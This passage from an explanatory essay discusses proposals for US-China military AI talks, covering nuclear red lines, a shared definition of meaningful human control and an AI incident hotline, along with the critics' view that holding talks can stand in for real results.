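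Jiang goes further, proposing explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The infrastructure protections would be the hardest to agree if they ruled out attacks ordered by people. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks to prepare for possible sabotage in a war. China denied it. A ban would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that kept such access while its rival gave it up would have a real advantage.

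He also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the same words for different levels of autonomy, as they already do with "autonomous". A definition would require no inspectors and reveal no secrets, but each government would have to admit, at least to itself, which of its weapons failed to meet the definition.

His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. On a call, the first country could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But automated exchanges can take seconds, while a call takes minutes even if somebody answers at once. The hotline would work best if both sides also programmed their defensive software to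 block an attack and then wait for a person before striking back.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. The Straits Times notes that China handles AI in its foreign ministry's arms control department, while the United States divides responsibility among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Bessent's Treasury has led the American side so far, so a Chinese arms control official might not know which American agency to contact about a drone.

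### When talks replace results

The case for such modest steps is that they could prevent a war even if the two countries remain rivals. War on the Rocks argues that well-defined efforts to communicate, especially in a crisis, are often better than the status quo. It adds that these efforts create shared expectations, so a departure from them could be an early warning. For example, if China usually gave notice of large drone exercises and suddenly stopped, American analysts would know to look more closely.

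Experts in both countries make similar arguments. CNAS (2026) called military AI the most tractable subject for talks. It said talks could "at best" help prevent AI from causing crises and let leaders stop a spiral into conflict. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that trust is low and getting harder to rebuild, and it prefers small practical steps to sweeping agreements. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao suggests starting with Sisson's idea of ranking the risks, which would let experts discuss dangers before their governments negotiate limits.

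Critics object that governments can treat holding talks as an achievement in itself. Officials can announce a new dialogue at every summit and use each meeting as a reason to postpone a harder decision. The maritime meetings under the 1998 agreement went on for years while the two sides repeated their positions on surveillance flights. A government that values the talks for their own sake may also avoid raising a violation for fear that the other side will walk out.

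A country can even gain from suspending talks. China cut off military contacts in 2022, and the United States spent more than a year trying to restore them. When they resumed, American officials presented this as a main result of Woodside, although it mostly restored what had existed before Pelosi's visit. The AI dialogue gives Beijing another set of talks it could suspend, and Washington could suspend them too.

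This objection is stronger against a general dialogue than against a channel with a specific job. Officials can hold ten meetings on "risks and benefits" without anyone being able to say whether they succeeded, but they can test whether a channel connects. Operators of the 1963 hotline exchanged test messages every hour. If American and Chinese officers tested the AI channel once a week, a run of unanswered tests would reveal a problem before a crisis did.

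The governments could also agree not to suspend the channel over unrelated disputes. The American and Soviet navies kept up their annual meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because both still needed to avoid collisions. China does not appear to have offered to continue any of its military talks with the United States during a dispute over Taiwan, when the two countries would be most likely to need them.
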